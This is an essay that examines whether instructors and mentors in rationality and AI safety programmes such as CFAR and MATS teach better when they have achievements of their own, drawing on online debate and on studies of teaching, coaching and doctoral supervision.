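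Kidd also argued that researchers tend to get more respect, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers, which drives potential founders away. A field-builder in the comments knew quite a few competent people who had left. This commenter complained that the field expects builders to be committed enough to ignore status, yet welcomes researchers who may only find the work interesting. Another commenter, apparently Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, agreed that low prestige had made it harder for MATS to hire. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and mentors at MATS, thought founding an organisation was already fairly high status once it had some momentum.

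If Kidd is right, the minimum rule would worsen the shortage by further lowering field-builders' status. Yudkowsky's main reason for the rule is also much weaker in AI safety, where most newcomers already want to become researchers, not teachers. That could change now that MATS has opened a Founding & Field-Building track, in autumn 2026 (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*), and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has the review of the path that Kidd had called for (*AI safety fieldbuilding*).

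The strongest replies to Kidd were about whether field-builders multiply effort in the right direction. One commenter had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was to make a participant who had no interest in AI safety want to work on it. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to help OpenAI make its models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. The workshops were recruiting for a research institute, so being close to research did not prevent the mistake.

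Habryka argued that founders in AI safety need to understand their problem better than ordinary founders do. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a safety organisation can keep its funding while doing useless or harmful work. He thought its leaders therefore need their own way of noticing errors, which they develop by working on the field's central problems and publishing their thinking, or by spending a long time under a mentor who has done so. He thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher or even attempted the kind of work the programme tried to cultivate. His position was the closest in the thread to Yudkowsky's rule, and his reason resembles Yudkowsky's worry about schools that cannot measure their results.

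Habryka also blamed Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for community-building that suffered from a poor understanding of AI. Kidd answered that Open Philanthropy had employed some of the best researchers on these questions, and that their work had informed its grants. If both are right, employing good researchers isn't enough to prevent the problem Habryka described.

Nanda generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation. He applied this to field-building too, though he thought it "a bit less dicey" than research. He was happy for a newcomer to found an organisation with an experienced partner, but struggled to think of one that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone asked about Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal that he began safety research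 on the side in 2022, paused his machine learning PhD, and started Apollo after joining MATS in early 2023. This is roughly the apprenticeship that the skin-in-the-game argument supports. Kidd reminded Nanda that he had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, but had since become one of the field's most effective mentors.

Kidd eventually agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, but maintained that founders could learn field-building, advocacy and product development on the job. A commenter objected that people who do not understand the field should not be building it. Kidd replied that the best field-building organisations came from people with field-building experience, such as his own at a university effective altruism group. He may be right, but this standard would let field-builders qualify entirely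 through earlier field-building, which is the circularity Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, suggested a compromise in a comment for Bergal's post. He agreed that the field does too little field-building, but wanted researchers to spend more of their time on it. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of teaching on Sundays. Shlegeris told Bergal that he encourages Redwood's staff to do this, but also thought that any rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days had "gotten wrecked by posterity".

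### How MATS divides the job

At MATS, a mentor supervises the research and a research manager helps the fellow plan and finish it, so one person need not be both an accomplished researcher and an attentive teacher. MATS's *Research Manager* advert of October 2026 requires two to five years' experience across some combination of project management, research management, people management, technical research, governance work and mentoring. Applicants must know the basic ideas of AI safety, but a PhD or a background in safety research is only desirable. By contrast, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) advert *Research Manager, AI Safety* requires experience of technical or governance research.

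Cameron, a former MATS research manager, describes the work in *About my Job*. Cameron studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance before joining MATS in 2025. The core of the job was a weekly meeting of about 30 minutes with each fellow, plus roughly an hour of follow-up. They discussed progress and well-being, set goals, and worked out what to ask the mentor. Cameron could often do this without a deep technical understanding of the research, because a fellow can benefit from questions about priorities or collaborators even if the manager knows the project only as "The Project With Alice".

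The division is not clean. Cameron, asked to divide 15 points among the parts of the role according to personal strengths, gave six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching. Cameron also found it hard to push back on fellows' plans, and warned that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead to uninformative experiments. A manager who has run such experiments would probably spot them sooner.

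Yudkowsky's formula can show what the pairing gains. Suppose a mentor scores 4 for teaching and 9 for research, while a research manager scores 9 and 2. The minimum rule gives them 4 and 2. If each leaves to the other whatever the other does better, the fellow gets the better score in both columns:

*R*(pair) = min(max(4, 9), max(9, 2)) = 9

That is the best case, since it assumes that the mentor has enough time for the fellow and that the manager notices when the mentor gives bad advice.

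The pairing also leaves open who chooses the mentors, which was Habryka's main complaint. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* advert of September 2026 describes a job that involves gathering opinions from a selection committee and advisers, then proposing how many fellows each mentor and line of research should get. The job requires excellent judgement of research, but a PhD or comparable experience is again only desirable, and suitable candidates include grantmakers and field-builders. MATS is betting that people can learn to judge research without having done much of it, provided they consult those who have.

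A commenter called Jeremy was unconvinced by such committees. He accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Kidd replied that the accusation referred to two mentors, and that experts in their field had taken part in a difficult decision. Jeremy answered that deferring to committees makes it easy to shirk responsibility, but he credited Kidd and his colleagues with defending their choices on the merits.

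For returning mentors, MATS also looks at fellows' ratings and at their later research and careers. Mary's defenders wanted this test in 2009, but it requires agreement about what a good student is. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standard with every programme, and cited better mentor ratings and coding scores. Habryka thought the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. He suspected that ratings had risen because more of the mentors now wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd disputed the claim about half the fellows, but said that Habryka's explanation of the ratings was basically correct and that the change was a good thing. Kidd would therefore think better of a mentor whose fellow runs excellent experiments but has no opinion about AI strategy, while Habryka would think worse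 of that mentor.

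## Do people with achievements of their own teach better?

Most of the dispute since 2009 has been about facts, though better data would not settle what Kidd and Habryka each want from a fellow. Yudkowsky suspected that instructors with secret identities would get better results, while the commenter who invented John and Mary thought they might not. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the reason might be that accomplished people attract better students, in which case their achievements don't help the people they teach. Another worry is that even someone with a distinguished past might lose touch after ten years of only teaching.

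### CFAR's change of mind

The Center for Applied Rationality is the closest anyone has come to building Yudkowsky's dojo, and Anna Salamon first worked on it at his suggestion. Between 2012 and 2020 it ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer, with roughly 1,900 attendances. Full-time staff did most of the teaching, and the center did not formally require them to have outside achievements.

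CFAR announced new workshops with an entirely "very-part-time" staff in September 2025, after what Salamon described as about five years of hibernation. She now suspected that teaching and developing classes for CFAR could be healthy, but that people needed to mix it with other things. "Eliezer said this first, but I didn't believe him," she added. She did not name the 2009 post, but she may have been thinking of it, since she had discussed her own credentials with him in its comments.

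Salamon explained the change more fully in CFAR's fundraising post that December. Her first reason was the instructors' health. Many had a very hard time between 2013 and 2020, which reminded some of them of touring bands, who often have to perform while exhausted. Her second was that people find it easier to ask whether an organisation should change course or close when they don't depend on it for their income and sense of purpose.

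Salamon mentioned a benefit to the teaching only as a bonus, separate from these two reasons. A few hours a week kept CFAR's material in the back of instructors' minds, and the rest of their lives then seemed to give them useful ideas about it. Her second reason is close to Yudkowsky's fear of groups that cannot admit mistakes, but he hoped to prevent that by changing whom students admire, while she hoped to change what instructors stand to lose.

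CFAR's new arrangement is also much looser than the minimum rule, because an instructor needs something else to do but strangers do not have to find it impressive. Some of the staff would probably meet that rule anyway. The current team includes Preston Greene, who taught rationality courses to undergraduates as a professor in Singapore.

Salamon also worries that workshop participants discover new ways of using their minds but get too little "grounding data", by which she means frequent signs from the physical world of whether the new way works. She contrasted this with Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert, where people experiment with their identities but also have to repair complicated electronics without spare parts. If a sculpture stays dark, they can see that the repair failed, even if they feel enlightened. She asked readers for suggestions. An instructor with another job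 gets some of this grounding at work, but the participants still spend four and a half days without it.

CFAR has measured some results, but mostly from the period when its instructors were full-time. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by Dan Keys, surveyed 135 people shortly before they attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, and again about a year later. A commenter under *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* highlighted the rise in conscientiousness of 0.24 standard deviations, which means the average participant scored higher a year later than about 59% of the group had beforehand. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from getting a year older, or from whatever had made people want to attend. People who felt they had benefited may also have been more willing to fill in the second survey.

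The evidence from the new workshops is mainly impressions. CFAR reported that the November 2025 workshop went "quite well". According to Salamon, participants were friendlier than before, and instructors enjoyed reading the exit surveys, which they used to find upsetting. Participants' favourite activity was taking turns working on a problem of their own while a partner helped, although similar activities in the past had left many people feeling hurried or attacked. CFAR held another workshop in January 2026 and scheduled a third for that autumn.

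Even if the new workshops turn out better, it will be hard to tell whether the part-time staff are the reason. At the same time, CFAR replaced about a third of the content, stopped treating workshops as a way to recruit for AI safety, and told instructors to claim less authority. Most of its donations in the earlier period came from donors worried about AI, and by December 2025 it had enough money to run for about four months, so it could hardly have afforded the old staff even if Salamon had wanted them back.

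People who were there also disagree about what went wrong. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director for much of that time, warned readers against the new workshops. He thought some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, which Salamon denied. If he is right, giving the same people shorter hours will not solve the problem. Salamon's change of mind carries some weight because she had run the full-time version for years and had once rejected Yudkowsky's advice. But it is one founder's judgement of one organisation, and it mostly concerns what full-time teaching did to the teachers.

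### Researchers in the classroom

Many people at universities both do research and teach, so universities are an obvious place to find out whether achievement and good teaching go together. Many academics are sure that they do. Marsh and Hattie (2002), in *The Relation Between Research Productivity and Teaching Effectiveness*, give the usual reasons. Active researchers hear of new findings before textbooks include them, and they can speak about their own work with an authenticity that teachers describing other people's work lack. Yudkowsky expected much the same benefit from instructors with real-world anecdotes.

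The education researchers Hattie and Marsh combined 498 correlations from 58 studies in *The relationship between research and teaching* (1996). They found almost no relationship between the quality of someone's research and the quality of their teaching, with an average correlation of 0.06. If both follow bell curves, about 22% of the best fifth of researchers would also be among the best fifth of teachers, compared with 20% if the two were unrelated. The type of university, the subject, and the way of measuring research or teaching made no difference.

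Critics objected that Hattie and Marsh had looked for a link between research and teaching in the wrong place, so the pair ran a new study of 182 academics in 20 departments of one university, described in *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (2004). The correlation between students' overall rating of a teacher and the teacher's number of publications was 0.03. It was also near zero for different kinds of publication and different aspects of teaching, and among academics who believed that their research improved their teaching. Departments with more research did not have better-rated teachers, which counts against the idea that a teacher can benefit just from working among researchers.

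Marsh had earlier suggested that the same abilities might make people good at both research and teaching, but that each takes time from the other, so the two effects cancel out. The new study found that academics who spent more time on research did spend less on teaching (the correlation was −0.33), but research ability and teaching ability were not significantly correlated.

Students choosing a lecturer by publications would do barely better than students choosing at random. Student ratings measure learning imperfectly, but these results would be surprising if a distinguished career gave teachers a large advantage in the classroom.

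The results are less damaging to the minimum rule itself. Yudkowsky set the bar low enough that most academics already have a secret identity, so Hattie and Marsh were largely comparing people above the bar with people further above it. A near-zero correlation in that group suggests that a school should not prefer a famous physicist to an obscure one, but it is little evidence about how well someone who has never done physics would teach it.

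Hattie and Marsh also warned against treating a zero correlation as proof that researchers make bad teachers. If research and teaching ability are unrelated, some people will be excellent at both, and a university can look for them. This partly answers the objection that Yudkowsky's rule would leave almost nobody to teach. If one person in ten teaches well enough and one in ten has achieved enough elsewhere, about one in a hundred will qualify. A small school could find enough teachers at that rate, but a movement that needed thousands would struggle.

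### Whether full-time teachers lose touch

In both the 1996 analysis and the later study, people who spent more time on research published more, but people who spent more time on teaching were not better teachers. So the commenter who feared that instructors with outside careers would neglect their teaching was probably too worried, at least about people who still teach regularly. But the people who taught most were not worse at it either, as they should have been if heavy teaching made people stale.

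One result even goes against Yudkowsky's ideal of teaching on Sundays. Better researchers tended to be better teachers among the academics who gave the largest share of their time to teaching, but worse teachers among those who gave the smallest share. A successful researcher who rarely teaches may get little practice or regard students as an interruption. The finding needs checking on more people, though, because Hattie and Marsh divided a sample of 182 in many ways, and some divisions will show a pattern by chance.

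Hardly any of these academics had given up research altogether, so the studies cannot show what happens to someone who only teaches for twenty years. They also concern subjects in which teachers can use other people's research to correct what they teach. A physics lecturer who has not done an experiment since 1995 can still use a current textbook. A rationality instructor has no comparable literature to rely on, which is the situation that worried Yudkowsky.

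### Advice from the best performers

Besides lecturing, teachers tell students what to do next. In *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of experiments with 8,693 adults, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether the people who are best at a task give better advice about it. Participants played simple games after reading advice from earlier players, without knowing how well those players had done. The best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's.

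The participants nevertheless thought that the best players' advice had helped them more, apparently because there was more of it and they took quantity for quality. This is a problem for judging instructors by how useful their students found them. The games are also a problem for the best defence of the minimum rule in the 2009 comments, that new students have little to go by except a teacher's own achievements, because an adviser's achievements would have been no guide to how much the advice helped.

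However, writing a few tips for a short game is very different from supervising someone for months. The advisers could not watch people play and correct their mistakes. They also had not spent years at the task, so even the best of them may have had little to pass on.

*Why Do Leaders Matter?* (2011), by Amanda Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, found the opposite among coaches in the National Basketball Association. Coaches who had been outstanding players won more of their games, and the advantage appeared within a new coach's first year. Former stars might get jobs with stronger teams, which would explain some of the difference, but a quick improvement after a change of coach is harder to explain that way.

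It is still unclear what the former stars contribute. They may understand the game better, or players may listen more to someone they watched on television as children. Coaches also choose who plays and decide tactics during the game, which teachers never do for students. The former stars' achievements were also in basketball, the same game they coach. A fortune made in property would satisfy Yudkowsky's demand for a life outside the dojo, but nobody has suggested that it would help a coach win more games.

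### Supervisors and their doctoral students

Mentoring in AI safety is more like supervising a doctorate than lecturing or coaching, and the evidence that a teacher's own achievements help students is much stronger for doctoral supervision. But eminent supervisors can choose among the best applicants. Suppose their students write three good papers each and other supervisors' students write two. If the eminent supervisors' students would have written 2.8 with an ordinary supervisor, the eminent supervisors added only 0.2 of a paper per student, and the selection of students accounts for the other 0.8.

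Fabian Waldinger found a way around this in *Quality Matters* (2010). In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect professors. Some mathematics departments, especially Göttingen's, lost several of the world's best mathematicians, while others lost nobody. The dismissals had nothing to do with how good the doctoral students were, so Waldinger could compare how students' prospects changed in the departments that lost eminent professors and in those that did not.

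The losses did lasting damage to students' careers. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10. These effects are large and hard to attribute to the selection of better students.

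The students' gains may not all come from better teaching. A famous professor can recommend a student to an editor or a hiring committee, and that help disappears when the professor is forced out. Waldinger also measured whole departments, so a student may have gained as much from a department seminar as from the supervisor. The source of the gains hardly matters to someone deciding where to do a PhD. It matters more to a training programme, because a mentor's contacts help one fellow beat another to a job, whereas better research skills add to what the field can do.

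In *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (2020), Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi used data on nearly 40,000 scientists to compare the students of mentors who later won a prize with the students of mentors who had similar records at the time but never won one. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. The students could not have chosen their mentors because of the prizes, which came later.

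The students may still have chosen their mentors well. An ambitious student who visits two laboratories can often tell which is more exciting, even if their publication lists look alike, and matching cannot correct for that. Such successes are also rare, so doubling or quadrupling the chance still leaves most students without a prize. Waldinger's study is better evidence that mentors cause the difference, but this study is better evidence that the difference extends beyond mathematics in one country.

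Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Good mentors apparently passed on something other than a research agenda. This slightly eases the worry that newcomers to AI safety will crowd into the topics established researchers already study, provided that mentors let them work on something else.

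Together with the classroom results, these studies suggest that a mentor's achievements matter most when the student is trying to learn the same kind of work and spends years close to someone doing it. That supports Habryka's demand for strong researchers more than it supports Yudkowsky's rule. The mathematicians Göttingen lost were eminent in mathematics, and their students wanted to be mathematicians. A rationality instructor's startup or organic farm is an achievement in a different field from the one being taught, and a four-and-a-half-day workshop is much more like a lecture course than a doctorate.

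### What AI safety programmes could measure

A MATS fellowship falls somewhere between a workshop and a doctorate. The best-known mentors can take the strongest applicants, so a simple comparison of the ratings and career records that MATS already collects would have the selection problem that Waldinger avoided. Comparing programmes is no easier, because a programme with more famous mentors probably also attracts stronger applicants and places them in jobs more easily.

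A programme could get better evidence from applicants whom more than one mentor would be happy to accept. If an experienced researcher and a less experienced one both wanted the same person, the programme could choose the mentor at random. A year or two later, reviewers who did not know the mentors' names could judge the fellows' work. Ideally, they would judge the choice of problem separately from the quality of the experiments, since Kidd and Habryka disagree about which matters more.

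Sample size would be a problem. Even if MATS could randomly assign all of its roughly 300 fellows a year, half to each kind of mentor, the difference would have to be about a third of a standard deviation or more for the programme to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In practice, only some fellows would have two willing mentors, and fellows who share a mentor do not count as fully separate cases, so the programme would need to combine several years of data.
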